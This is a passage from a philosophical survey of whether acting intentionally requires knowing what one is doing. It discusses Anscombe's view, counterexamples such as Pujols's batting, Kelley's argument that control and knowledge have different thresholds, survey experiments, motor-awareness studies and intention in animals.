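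Another explanation of this case is that Artemis was aiming at the statue, so her skill doesn't explain why she hit the deer. Suppose instead that she is in a field full of papier-mâché deer and happens to aim at the only real one. By the standard many philosophers apply to the one real barn among the fakes, she doesn't know she is shooting a deer, because she would have thought the same about any of the statues. Yet she picked out an animal, aimed at it and hit it, so she seems to have shot it intentionally. Beddor and Pavese would have to deny that the shooting was intentional or say that she knew after all.

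Their definition of control also seems to include too much. In Pavese's example, an unlucky clown stumbles on his way to the stage. He knows through his skill that he is tumbling down the stairs, but he is hardly in control of the fall. This doesn't damage the argument, which requires only that knowledge be necessary for control.

The patient who clenches his fist under an anaesthetic is a harder case for Beddor and Pavese. They point out that people normally feel their fist closing and so know that they are clenching it. If the patient doesn't feel this, they find it less clear that he clenches his fist intentionally. Beddor and Pavese suggest that the carbon copier may lack control because he isn't checking his copies, or that control may require him to know only that he is taking some possible means to making ten. The second suggestion gives up the plain knowledge requirement. Since they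 let the patient rely on evidence from his body, their argument could at most show that agents must know what they are doing, not that they know it without observation.

### Knowledge in a notebook

If control consists in knowledge, a person must have that knowledge for as long as they are acting, which may be several days. Carter and Andrada (2024) discuss this in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, adapting a pair of examples from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga is driving from New York to Los Angeles, which takes about fifty hours, and has memorised the route. Otto is making the same trip, but he has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the route in a notebook he always carries, where he writes whatever he needs to remember.

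Inga can't be thinking "I am driving to Los Angeles" for fifty hours, and someone driving home on autopilot may not be thinking about the drive. A defender of the knowledge requirement therefore has to count stored knowledge that Inga can recall when she needs it. Otto can also retrieve what is in his notebook. Carter and Andrada argue that if all knowledge is in the head, the requirement wrongly implies that Otto is not driving to Los Angeles intentionally. They take no side on whether the requirement is true, but think its defenders should accept Clark and Chalmers's view that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if it plays the same role as memory in the brain.

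This argument is more convincing for Otto's route than for his destination. If Otto has to open his notebook to find out where he is going, he is rather like Anna at the fridge, who had forgotten what she came for. If he remembers that he is driving to Los Angeles and looks up only the next turning, the knowledge that Anscombe required is in his head. Otto also has to read the notebook. Carter and Andrada can call this a way of remembering, but it is harder to call what he learns from it knowledge without observation.

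Carter and Andrada make a similar point about know-how. Neil Harbisson is colour-blind, but a device in his skull turns colours into sounds. Suppose a museum hires him to choose the colours for its interior and he chooses well. He does so intentionally, unlike a colour-blind decorator who picks colours at random and gets lucky. Carter and Andrada conclude that Harbisson's know-how depends partly on the device. One could instead say that the device is equipment he needs to use his know-how, as a pianist needs a piano. Either way, he controls how the colours go together, and he could not do it with his brain alone.

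### One hit in three

Shepherd and Carter challenge the link between control and knowledge with an example from baseball. A batter gets a *hit* if he strikes the ball into the field and it evades the defenders long enough for him to run to first base. In 2003 Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, meaning he got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official attempts, compared with a major-league average of .263. Suppose that Pujols intends to get a hit, believes as he swings that he is getting one, and succeeds. Shepherd and Carter hold that he gets the hit intentionally but doesn't know, as he swings, that he is getting it, because such a belief would be false nearly two times in three.

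The Pujols example is meant to avoid the complaint that the copier's success is like winning a lottery. Pujols has practised for years, and he judges the pitch and times his swing with great skill. Shepherd and Carter accept that some successes are too rare to be intentional, even for an expert. A professional golfer makes a hole-in-one about once in 3,000 tries, and they hesitate to say that anyone does this intentionally. But Pujols got 212 hits in 157 games, and it would be strange to call them all flukes.

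Pujols's skill explains more than the difference between his rate of hits and the average major-league player's rate of about one in four, because the average player is also extremely skilled. Most people would hardly ever get a hit against a professional pitcher. The rate of success is also a poor measure of control. Pujols fails most of the time, but his successes come from what he does with the bat, while in Kirley's dice game you win five times out of six and never win intentionally.

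Shepherd and Carter explain the example by saying that knowledge requires safety, the condition Williamson also relied on. On Duncan Pritchard's version, a belief is safe if it would be true in most similar situations in which the person formed it in the same way. Pujols's belief is unsafe because in many similar situations he swings with the same confidence and a fielder catches the ball. Intentional success must also be more than luck, but it is compatible with many more failures in similar situations than knowledge is.

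We can't tell from a season's average how safe Pujols's belief is on a particular swing. Shepherd and Carter allow that if he sees the pitch early and knows exactly how to deal with it, he may know that he is getting a hit. They need only some hits that were less secure than this but not flukes, and there must have been plenty among the 212.

Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety, but Shepherd and Carter argue that two other theories give the same result. Ernest Sosa holds that a person knows something when they are right because of an intellectual competence, a highly reliable disposition to form true beliefs in normal conditions. People can have such knowledge in unsafe surroundings, such as the field of fake barns. But Pujols's way of forming beliefs about his hits is only as reliable as his batting, and Shepherd and Carter suggest that knowledge requires reliability closer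 to 90 per cent. On the other theory, knowing something requires being able to rule out the *relevant* ways of being wrong. To know that there is a hand in front of me, I must be able to tell it from a foot, but I needn't be able to tell it from a perfect computer simulation of a hand. For Pujols, hitting the ball straight to a fielder is a highly relevant possibility, and he often can't rule it out even as the bat meets the ball.

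### Is practical knowledge exempt?

A follower of Anscombe may object that these theories are about speculative knowledge, whereas Pujols's knowledge of his own action is practical. Shepherd and Carter reply by asking how the action in progress has to be related to its success. If it need not be related at all, then Pujols has practical knowledge that he is getting a hit whatever happens to the ball. In that case his thought agrees with what happens only by accident, and Frost has argued that Anscombe can't have meant this by knowledge.

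Suppose instead that the action must be suitably related to its success. Will Small says that it must be no accident if the agent succeeds and "some accident" if they don't. But when Pujols fails to get a hit, there need not have been an accident, because failure is a normal result of batting. He doesn't always make a mistake, either. He may judge the pitch correctly, swing as he should and send the ball to a fielder who happens to be standing there. This fits poorly with Anscombe's remark that "the mistake is in the performance", since there may be nothing in the performance for Pujols to correct.

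Small could reply that Pujols intentionally swings and tries for a hit, but never intentionally gets one. That reply is consistent, but the same would then be true of many other things that people do with skill and on purpose. A more modest reply is that Pujols at least knows that he is swinging the bat. Shepherd and Carter consider this a large concession, because it drops the requirement that people know they are doing whatever they do intentionally. They leave open whether the modest reply is true.

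In a 2020 paper that Shepherd and Carter discuss, Pavese proposes that agents need only know how *likely* they are to succeed. Sarah Moss has argued that people can know probabilities much as they know other things. An archer who can't rule out a sudden gust of wind may still know that he is likely enough to hit the target by shooting as he does, and Pujols may know that he has a fair chance of a hit.

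Shepherd and Carter reply with the example of Ticha, a basketball player who underrates herself. She thinks a shot has about a 25 per cent chance of going in when it has a 50 per cent chance, and she scores. Her belief about her chances is false, but she seems to score intentionally. Pavese might say that Ticha also believes, truly, that she has *at least* a 25 per cent chance, and that this is likely enough. Their other player Marcus is a harder case. He makes about 35 per cent of his shots and believes that every one is going in. He still sometimes scores intentionally, but if he has a true belief that his chances are decent, it rests on blind confidence, so it is hardly knowledge.

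### Two thresholds

Kelley thinks that there is a general reason why philosophers keep finding counterexamples like these. Knowledge and intentional action each require enough of something that comes in degrees, and she sees no reason why enough of one should guarantee enough of the other. Her argument uses "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge:

1. Knowledge requires a sufficient degree of warrant.
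2. Intentional action requires a sufficient degree of control.
3. If any knowledge requirement is true, then whenever someone has enough control to do A intentionally, they must have some belief about doing A that has enough warrant to be knowledge.
4. There is good reason to think that no such necessary connection exists.
5. So there is good reason to think that no knowledge requirement is true.

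Kelley leaves open what warrant and control are, so most philosophers can accept the first two premises, though she suspects Anscombe would not have accepted them. The third premise also covers weaker requirements, such as that agents know what they are *trying* to do.

To support the fourth premise, Kelley argues that defenders of the requirement haven't explained why the thresholds should coincide. Pavese has argued that if I am in control of what I am doing, I could not easily have failed, so my belief that I am doing it could not easily have been false. Valaris (2021) also defends the requirement, in *Knowledge Out of Control*, but Kelley credits him with seeing a gap in Pavese's argument, since control might exclude fewer possible failures than knowledge does. Valaris replies that, because the knowledge is practical, whatever threatens its safety also threatens the agent's control. Kelley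 answers that a threat to control need not destroy it. People can act intentionally with less than complete control, and Valaris doesn't show that they lose sufficient control exactly when they lose sufficient warrant.

Kevin Falvey's defence of Anscombe faces the same difficulty. He holds that people are entitled to assume they are doing what they intend unless they have reason to doubt it. Kelley imagines someone with a time limit trying to solve a Rubik's cube for the first time. They have every reason to expect to fail, but they turn out to have a natural talent for it and solve the cube. At the start they aren't entitled to believe that they are solving it, yet they seem to be solving it intentionally.

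In *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, Lam (2026) objects to such entitlements for a different reason. Lam accepts that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, but criticises philosophers who explain this knowledge by borrowing an account of how we know our own minds. According to Lam, their main argument neither proves that agents have the entitlement nor explains where it comes from. If that is right, anyone who relies on entitlement must find another source of warrant before they can show that agents always have enough of it.

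Kelley also gives a positive reason for thinking that the control and warrant thresholds differ. She thinks we use the concept of intentional action partly to pick out behaviour for which we can assess people, for example by giving them credit or judging their character. She concludes that how much control is enough depends on ethical considerations, in a broad sense that covers all norms about what to do. She cites experiments in which people were more willing to call a lucky success intentional when lives were at stake. She argues that even if ethics only influences the control threshold and doesn't fix it, the two thresholds will differ unless ethics influences the warrant threshold in the same way.

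Many philosophers think that practical stakes affect knowledge. If a mistake would be disastrous, I may need better evidence to know something. Kelley replies that high stakes can move the thresholds for knowledge and intentional action in opposite directions. Suppose that while Fred is typing his guess, someone offers him another way to shut down the reactor. He should not refuse on the assumption that he is already entering the right code. So the danger raises the warrant he needs for knowledge, whereas the experiments suggest that it lowers the control he needs to act intentionally.

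A defender could still say that we assess people only for what they *know* they are doing. If a friend has no idea that they are hurting my feelings, I won't usually hold it against them in the same way. Kelley answers that what matters is whether my friend is aware of hurting me at all. Suppose they mean to hurt me and correctly believe that they are succeeding, but have just lost one of their reasons for thinking that the insult will work. They may no longer know that they are hurting me, but I can resent it just as much.

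The example of the friend supports Kelley better than the example of Fred does. Beddor and Pavese think Fred clearly does not enter the code intentionally, and people who disagree may just want to praise him for saving lives. Kelley admits that the stakes might affect only when people are willing to call an action intentional, not whether it is intentional. But the insult involves no lucky guess, and losing a little evidence makes no difference to whether my friend hurt me on purpose.

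Different considerations affect the thresholds for intentional action and for knowledge, but every action that meets the first might still meet the second. Similarly, in many countries everyone old enough to vote is also old enough to drive, though lawmakers chose the two ages for different reasons. But the knowledge requirement implies that every possible action that meets the threshold for intentional action also meets the one for knowledge, and without an explanation that would be a remarkable coincidence. Pujols's hits also suggest that some actions meet only the first threshold, since we give him credit for a hit because of his skill, without asking how sure he could have been when he swung.

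Kelley's argument is less convincing against the claim that agents must know what they are trying to do. She has to assume that someone could have a true belief about what they were trying to do without enough warrant to know it, and such cases are hard to find. She is also less confident that the argument applies to know-how. Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, appeals to "ability-constituting knowledge" to reconcile causal theorists with Anscombe's followers. Pujols has a great hitter's abilities, but having them is not the same as knowing that this swing is producing a hit.

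### How common are the exceptions?

In the chapter *Practical Knowledge* of his 2019 guide, Schwenkler accepts that Anscombe's claim is false "in full generality". But he thinks its spirit survives the unusual situations in which it fails, because acting with knowledge is the standard form of intentional action. On his view, if someone acts intentionally without knowing what they are doing, some special circumstance must explain why.

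Shepherd and Carter find exceptions in ordinary situations, both in sport and in everyday life. Professional golfers sink a little over half of their eight-foot putts. Beth tries to crack eggs without letting any run down the side of the bowl, and often fails. Rick tries to shave over a rough patch of skin without drawing blood, and sometimes manages it.

How common the exceptions seem depends partly on which descriptions of an action we count. Beth knows that she is making breakfast, holding an egg and cracking it, but she may not know that she is cracking it *cleanly*. Most of what people do intentionally in a day is easy for them, and they know that they are doing it, so Schwenkler may be right that knowledge is the normal case. But people also attempt difficult things every day, and when they succeed without knowing that they are succeeding, often the only explanation is that the task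 was difficult. Difficulty is hardly a special circumstance, so Shepherd and Carter seem to be right that the exceptions are not unusual.

If the requirement holds only in normal cases, it can't explain why Fred and Artemis don't act intentionally. This drawback, which Beddor and Pavese pointed out, is real, but a theory of control could explain these cases without appealing to knowledge. Fred had no skill that could lead him to the right digits, and Artemis's skill had no bearing on whether a deer was standing behind the statue.

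Shepherd and Carter suggest that we might understand "people who act intentionally know what they are doing" as we do "cats have tails", which is true even though some cats have none. They lean more towards the view that controlled execution is essential to intentional action and that knowledge often improves control. They connect the stronger knowledge requirement with an "angelic" picture of agency, in which success is almost guaranteed, and prefer a picture that suits fallible animals.

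## Experiments on action without awareness

Philosophers who disagree about Pujols or the carbon copier mostly rely on their own sense of when the word "intentionally" fits. For *Intentional action without knowledge*, Vekony, Mele and Rose (2021) surveyed 500 American adults instead. Surveys like theirs can show how people use the word, but finding out what agents know about their own actions requires studying people while they act, including people whose nerves or brains no longer give them normal information about their bodies.

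### Andy in the dark

Moral disapproval can easily distort a survey about intentional action. Vekony and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Lanteri, which used a story about the head of a company who launches a product without knowing how it will affect the environment. When the product turned out to harm the environment, 58 per cent of people said he had done so intentionally, compared with only 7 per cent when it turned out to help. Lanteri also didn't ask whether people thought the man knew what he was doing. Vekony and colleagues therefore used stories with little at stake morally and also asked about knowledge and awareness.

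In their first study, 250 people each read one of five stories about Andy, who succeeds at a certain shot 92 per cent of the time. In one story he is practising basketball free throws. Just as the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power, and thunder drowns out every other sound. He can't tell whether the ball went in, but it did. People rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Across the five stories, the average rating was 5.06 for the statement that Andy sank the shot intentionally, 2.38 for the statement that he knew he was sinking it, and 2.20 for the statement that he was aware of sinking it. In a story about miniature golf, the average for "intentionally" was only 4.40, which is not reliably above the midpoint of 4.

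The second study, with another 250 people, was about habits. In one story, Suzy locks her door every morning when she leaves for work. One day she is so preoccupied that she locks it without being aware of it, and she has to walk back from her car to check. In stories of this kind, the average ratings were 4.88 for "intentionally", 3.32 for knowledge and 3.05 for awareness. Some participants seem not to have accepted that Suzy was unaware, so Vekony and colleagues looked separately at the 133 who denied both knowledge and awareness. Their average for "intentionally" was 4.38, lower but still above the midpoint.

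Vekony and colleagues describe these as majority responses, though they report averages and not how many people agreed. Even so, the results count against the knowledge requirement as a description of how people ordinarily talk. They also count against the weaker requirement that agents be *aware* of what they are doing, which Anscombe's question "Why?" seemed to support.

The stories about Andy are less of a problem for Anscombe than they seem, because he stops knowing what is happening only after he has done his part. In the story with the highest rating for "intentionally" (5.40), a drunken fan's beer bottle knocks him unconscious just as he hits a hockey puck. Participants can't have thought that he was doing anything intentionally while unconscious, so they were presumably judging what he did before the bottle hit him. In *Factive Mindreading in the Folk Psychology of Action*, Pavese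 reports a referee's suggestion that the lights should go out just *before* Andy releases the ball, since it is then much less clear that he sinks the shot intentionally.

Andy may even have known, as he let go of the ball, that he was sinking the shot. Shepherd and Carter suggested that knowledge requires a reliability of around 90 per cent, and Andy's is 92. Kneer defends Anscombe along similar lines in *Success and Knowledge in action*. He holds that an agent's belief can be justified enough for knowledge even if the agent can't tell that it is, and that once an action has succeeded, we can truly say that the agent knew he was succeeding. The people surveyed didn't say this about Andy, but they had read that he was "completely unaware of whether he sank the shot", so it would have been odd for them to add that he knew.

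### Drivers on autopilot

Pavese replies that people may call Andy's shot intentional because they credit him with knowing that he is taking up his position, aiming and throwing *in order to* sink the ball. Vekony and colleagues didn't ask about this knowledge. The reply is fair for Andy but less convincing for Suzy. Pavese suggests that people would credit her with knowing where to find her keys, but someone can know where her keys are and have no idea what she is doing with them.

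Pavese's reply to Sarah Paul's objection about drivers on autopilot offers a better answer about Suzy. On this view, the driver needs only to be in a position to know what he is doing. If somebody had stopped Suzy with her hand on the key and asked why she was locking the door, she would probably have said straight away that she was leaving for work, rather than "I was not aware I was doing that."

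A critic can object that the question itself would have drawn Suzy's attention to her hand, so that she found out what she was doing by noticing it. Someone tapping their foot can also notice it when asked, and Anscombe took such noticing as a sign that the tapping was not intentional. But unlike the foot-tapper, Suzy could say what the locking was for. So the best case for counting her action as intentional seems to be that it served one of her purposes that morning. It is harder to say whether she knew she was locking the door, and by the time she reached the car she certainly didn't know that she had.

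### Lucky emails and stopped clocks

Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, found that people's judgments about whether an agent acted intentionally depend a good deal on whether the agent's belief is true only by luck. This suggests that people think knowledge has something to do with acting intentionally. In one of their stories, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague got a promotion. He believes that Ed got it and that a certain email address is Ed's. In fact Susan got it, and the address is Susan's, so his message to "Our New Supervisor" reaches the right person. In the comparison story, Alvin correctly believes that Susan got the promotion and that the address is hers.

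The other stories follow the same pattern. An employee who hates cruises wants to lose a lottery for one, and either picks a number at random out of a million or knows which number will win. A desert guide leads thirsty travellers towards what looks like water, and it is either really water or a mirage with a hidden pool nearby. A spy has to send a signal at exactly four o'clock, and her clock either works or stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Each participant read one version and rated statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). The average ratings were:

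| Story | People | Agent knows (lucky version) | Agent acted intentionally (ordinary version) | Agent acted intentionally (lucky version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | −13.6 | 43.1 | −9.8 |
| Lottery | 157 | 15.4 | 43.7 | 2.1 |
| Mirage | 159 | −26.3 | 28.3 | −10.8 |
| Stopped clock | 157 | −12.2 | 44.2 | 13.9 |
| Stopped clock, reworded | 158 | −12.8 | 46.4 | 11.5 |

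In every story, luck made people much less willing to say "intentionally", but it didn't always make them unwilling. They tended to deny that the spy with the stopped clock knew it was four o'clock, yet they tended to agree that she intentionally sent the signal at four. In the lottery story, by contrast, people leaned towards saying that the employee knew he would lose but were neutral about whether he lost intentionally, apparently because he had no way of bringing the loss about.

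Pavese and colleagues tested whether agents must know the *means* to what they do, for example that writing to this address is a way to reach the new supervisor. They point out that this requirement is weaker than Anscombe's and is compatible with the results about Andy and Suzy. They also asked participants whether the agents knew *how* to do what they did, and luck usually lowered those ratings too. Statistical analysis of four of the experiments fitted the idea that denying knowledge leads people to deny know-how, which in turn leads them to deny that the action was intentional. But in all four, luck lowered the ratings for "intentionally" by more than this chain could explain, so people may be responding partly to the luck itself.

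Know-how also seems to matter when nobody's belief is true by luck. Pavese and Henne studied 843 people's judgments in *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*. In one story, Jane presses a button that opens one of ten doors at random. She knows there is a car behind door three, and door three opens. People were more reluctant to say that she intentionally opened door three (−28 on average, across several such stories) than that she intentionally won the car (−11), although she could win the car only by opening the door. They also thought that she knew how to win the car better than she knew how to open the door, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in their judgments about intention. When Pavese and Henne directly changed what the agent knew how to do, the ratings for "intentionally" shifted in a morally loaded story but not significantly in a neutral one.

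### Actions that never happened

Vekony and Rushing later cast doubt on the method behind Vekony's own survey. According to Florida State University's *Graduate students Renee Rushing and Romy Vekony publish article in Analysis*, participants were comfortable saying someone had intentionally performed an action that did not occur. Either people are badly confused about intentional action, or asking them directly whether someone "did A intentionally" is an unreliable way to find out what they think. Rushing and Vekony prefer the second explanation.

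They are probably right, because it is hard to believe that anyone thinks a person can intentionally open a window that stays shut. More likely, participants sometimes take "He did it intentionally" to mean "He meant to do it". Andy certainly meant to sink his shot. If participants were agreeing only to that, we can't learn from their ratings whether he could sink it intentionally without knowing he was doing so.

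But people can't always understand the question this way, because they tended to deny that Alvin had intentionally written to the new supervisor even though he meant to. Perhaps they understand it differently in different stories. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* reports four experiments that support this for side effects. When a side effect was harmful, people took the question to be whether the agent had acted knowing that harm would follow. When it was helpful, they took the question to be whether helping was the agent's aim or his reason for acting.

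The answers people can choose from also affect the results. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, people rarely called a bad side effect intentional when they could choose among several descriptions, such as that the agent had brought it about "knowingly". Vekony and colleagues gave people no such choice, so we don't know how many would still say that Andy sank the shot intentionally if they could say instead that he meant to sink it and was good enough to succeed. For now, the surveys give some support to the examples of the copier and Pujols, but they couldn't settle the matter if those examples were in doubt.

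### The hand behind the mirror

Psychologists have tested more directly how much people know about their movements. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, asked people to trace straight lines away from themselves on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a line from a computer screen in its place. On some trials the computer tilted the line to one side by up to ten degrees, so people had to move their hand towards the other side to make it look straight. They succeeded, but when asked which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had turned and tended to report the straight path they had seen.

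Larger distortions can also go unnoticed. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people following a target moved differently under a distortion of 20 degrees but didn't distinguish it from no distortion. They did notice one of 60 degrees. In *Altered visual feedback from an embodied avatar unconsciously influences movement amplitude*, 27 people watched a virtual arm in place of their own and adjusted their muscle effort to suit it. Only 3 of them suspected that anyone had altered what they saw.

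Control of walking can also stay good while awareness of it gets worse. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, people walked towards a goal while a display showed their path either accurately or turned by up to 30 degrees. They accepted the path as their own on 96 per cent of the accurate trials and 6 per cent of those with the largest turn, switching from mostly accepting it to mostly rejecting it at about 15 degrees. When a second task distracted them, they more often accepted paths that were 10 or 15 degrees out, but they walked along much the same route as before.

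These findings are compatible with the claim that people know what they are intentionally doing. The people at the tablet knew they were drawing a straight line on the screen. They didn't know that they were also moving their hand to the left, for example, so they weren't doing that intentionally. Similarly, the man at the pump knows that he is pumping but knows hardly anything about the muscles in his arm. As Kneer notes, Anscombe held that people know their actions only under particular descriptions, so they may know the wider description but not the fine movements. She also denied that someone opening a window first asks, "Let me see, what are my movements bringing about?" The experiments tend to support her here, because people didn't infer what they were drawing from their hand movements.

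*Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (Fasola, Betka and colleagues, 2026) also fits this reply. Participants did the same reaching task with a joystick and by leaning with the whole body. They were about equally aware of their movements with both methods, both when the display was accurate and when it was distorted in a way that made their correction help the reach. Perhaps people in such cases mainly keep track of how they are moving towards the goal, whichever part of the body they use.

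But the experiments are a bigger problem for the claim that people know their actions *without observation*. The people at the tablet knew their line was straight because they could see it. They were wrong about where their hand was going, which they were supposed to know without looking. The position of one's limbs was Anscombe's own example of something people know without observation, and the experiments suggest that sight easily overrides our other sources of information about it. Anscombe could answer that a trick with a mirror doesn't show that we lack this knowledge in normal conditions, just as a visual illusion doesn't show that we never know anything by sight. That seems right. She could add that even with the mirror, people knew without looking that they were drawing *a* line, though not that it was straight.

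People may also know more about their movements than they report. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick. The computer turned the cursor's path on 79 per cent of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. People reached the target whether or not they noticed the turn, and they noticed it 67 per cent of the time. After each trial they said whether the cursor had been turned and rated how sure they were. When they said that nothing had been wrong, they were less sure the further the cursor had strayed from the straight path.

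So people who "didn't notice" the turn were often registering something. Pereira and colleagues also calculated that someone who relied only on how far the cursor had strayed, and who raised as many false alarms as the participants, would have detected 42 per cent of the turns. The participants must therefore have had some further source of information. It may have been feeling in the hand or some record of the commands the brain had sent to it, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Anscombe would need this source to be something other than evidence. Even then, being a little unsure that all is well is far from knowing that one's hand is going to the left.

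### Acting without bodily feeling

A man known to researchers as IW lost all sense of touch, movement and position below the neck after a viral infection at the age of 19. He can still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves that move his muscles are undamaged. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that at first he couldn't make any controlled movement. He has since taught himself to move by watching his limbs and imagining where they should be. He has to think about everything he does, even sitting, and says that a head cold is enough to send him to bed.

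Not everyone recovers as much. According to *Does Proprioception Influence Human Spatial Cognition?*, a woman known as GL lost the same kinds of feeling at 31, and her loss begins at the mouth. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* reports that she never regained the ability to walk unaided and gave up trying because it demanded too much of her.

IW acts intentionally, and there is no reason to doubt that he knows what he is doing. He probably thinks about his actions more than most people do. His case therefore counts against Pickard's view that agents know their actions through the body sense, at least as an account of everyone. But it doesn't simply favour Anscombe, who compared the eyes to an aid that keeps one's handwriting legible. IW relies on his eyes for much more than that. He has to look to find out whether his arm has gone where he meant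 it to, like the man at the pump who watches his gauge. His case therefore threatens the claim that agents always know what they are doing without observation, but not the claim that they know what they are doing.

IW is a better example for Anscombe when he can't see. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* describes tests in which he bent his wrist back and forth without seeing it. As long as his hand touched nothing, he seemed unaware of where it was or whether it was moving. He could still make larger or smaller movements as required. If asked what he was doing, he could have correctly said that he was bending his wrist, although he could neither see nor feel the movement.

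His intention alone does not seem to have given him this knowledge, since he would presumably have said the same thing if someone had quietly held his wrist still. Whether he knows depends on how likely such interference is, just as the knowledge of the woman who writes with her eyes shut depends on her pen working. In a laboratory where people carefully keep his hand clear of obstacles, I think he knows he is bending his wrist. He may be the clearest actual case of someone who knows what he is doing without observing it.

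### Arms that do not move

Some people whose left side is paralysed after damage to the right half of the brain deny that anything is wrong. Doctors call this *anosognosia for hemiplegia*. A patient asked to raise the left arm may say that it is up while it lies still on the bed.

In 2008, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested four patients who denied their paralysis and four who did not. They put a realistic rubber hand where the patient's left hand would be. The patients who denied their paralysis were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved when they had just tried to move it themselves than when they expected the experimenter to move it. Their intention to move seems to have made them ignore what they saw.

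One explanation, set out in *Modulation of Motor Awareness*, is that awareness of moving normally comes from a prediction. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will feel and look like, and compares this prediction with the signals that come back. On this theory, people are aware of the movement they predict rather than the one they make. In an experiment by Haggard and Magno, a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement delayed people's hand movements considerably, but hardly changed the time at which they thought they had moved. A patient whose brain still makes the prediction but fails to detect the mismatch would feel as if he had raised his arm.

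The patients don't raise their arms, intentionally or otherwise, so they are not a counterexample to the knowledge requirement. But they cast doubt on the idea that an agent's confident sense of what they are doing, formed without observation, amounts to *knowledge*. If the theory is correct, a healthy person who raises an arm and a patient who only seems to himself to raise one may be relying on the same kind of prediction. The same puzzle arises for the woman at the blackboard, although there the fault is in the chalk rather than the agent.

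Anscombe's defenders can say that a damaged capacity tells us little about an intact one, just as one person's hallucination doesn't show that the rest of us can't see. Healthy people can also find out when an arm has failed to move as they intended, an ability the patients have lost. But this ability seems to depend partly on the senses. In *Proprioception as a sensory root for body and motor awareness*, patients with right-sided brain damage were more likely to deny their paralysis if they had a reduced sense of limb position. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* reports that even healthy people become worse at spotting their own errors after practising with unreliable visual feedback. If we trust what people say they are doing partly because they would normally notice a mistake through their senses, then their knowledge isn't independent of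 observation, even when they aren't using observation as evidence.

### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Anscombe's test for intentional action relies on people's answers to the question "Why?", and these answers can be badly wrong. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On some trials, they then handed over the photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, they secretly handed over the face the person had not chosen.

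People noticed the switch at the time on only about 13 per cent of these trials. Counting everyone who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to no more than 26 per cent. In the rest, people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*. It is more striking than Nisbett and Wilson's work on people who chose between identical goods, because Nisbett and Wilson had to infer what influenced those choices, whereas we can be certain that nobody chose a face for earrings it didn't have.

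Choice blindness casts doubt on the claim that people's answers to "Why?" are reliable. If people can so easily invent an explanation and can't tell it from a real one, they may often be inventing explanations even when nobody has switched the photographs. This matters most to the argument that acting for a reason consists partly in knowing an explanation of what one is doing. But choice blindness doesn't threaten the claim that people know what they are doing. When participants pointed at a face, they knew that they were pointing and that they were choosing the woman they found more attractive, and choice blindness doesn't show that they had to observe themselves to know this.

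This worry has limits. Johansson and Hall's participants were explaining a choice they had already made, and they may have forgotten what drew them to the first face. They were also explaining a preference, and people often like one face better than another for no reason they could give. Anscombe's central examples are about a person's purpose in acting. If the man at the pump says that he is pumping to fill the cistern, we can check his answer against what he does next, since he should stop when the cistern is full and look for a leak if it stays empty. The person who praises the earrings has already chosen, so there is no later part of the choice to check the answer against.

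## Intentional action in animals and infants

A cat, a dog or a six-month-old baby can't answer the question "Why?" at all, whereas a person asked why they chose a face they didn't choose can at least give a false reason, such as liking the earrings. If acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing, and people show this knowledge by saying what they are doing, this seems to exclude every creature that can't talk. Yet a cat creeping up on a bird certainly seems to be acting on purpose.

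### The cat and the bird

Anscombe agreed that a cat can have intentions. "We certainly ascribe intention to animals," she wrote in section 47 of *Intention*, because we describe their behaviour in the way we describe what people do intentionally. We say what *further* the cat is doing in an action we could describe in more physical terms. The cat is stalking a bird in crouching and slinking along, just as the man at the pump is replenishing the water supply in moving his arm. She added that the cat perceives the bird, and that it matters what the cat does if it catches the bird.

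She denied, however, that the cat *expresses* its intention. Wittgenstein had given a cat stalking a bird as an example of the natural expression of an intention. Anscombe replied that one might as well say that a stalling car expresses the fact that it will soon stop. Fear has natural expressions, such as a shriek, but she thought that only words or conventional gestures could express an intention. Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, traces the difference to the fact that an expression of intention, such as "I'm going to catch the early train", describes a future action, whereas a shriek describes nothing. A cat can't describe its future actions, but it can still have an intention, because having one doesn't require having a description in mind.

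If "intentional" does not name an inner act, animals and people can both have intentions, although only people express them. Anscombe writes in her table of contents that the term "relates to a form of description of events", and that when we call an action intentional, we don't mention any extra feature it had at the time. On her view, we supply the words that describe a cat's intention, and they are correct if its crouching, watching and pouncing fit together in the right way. If an intention were an inner act that contained a description, the cat would need something like words inside it.

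In "Under a Description" (1979) she applied this to a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed. Somebody has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. The bird intentionally lands on the twig but does not intentionally land in bird-lime, although there is only one landing. "That the bird is not a language-user has no bearing on this," she wrote.

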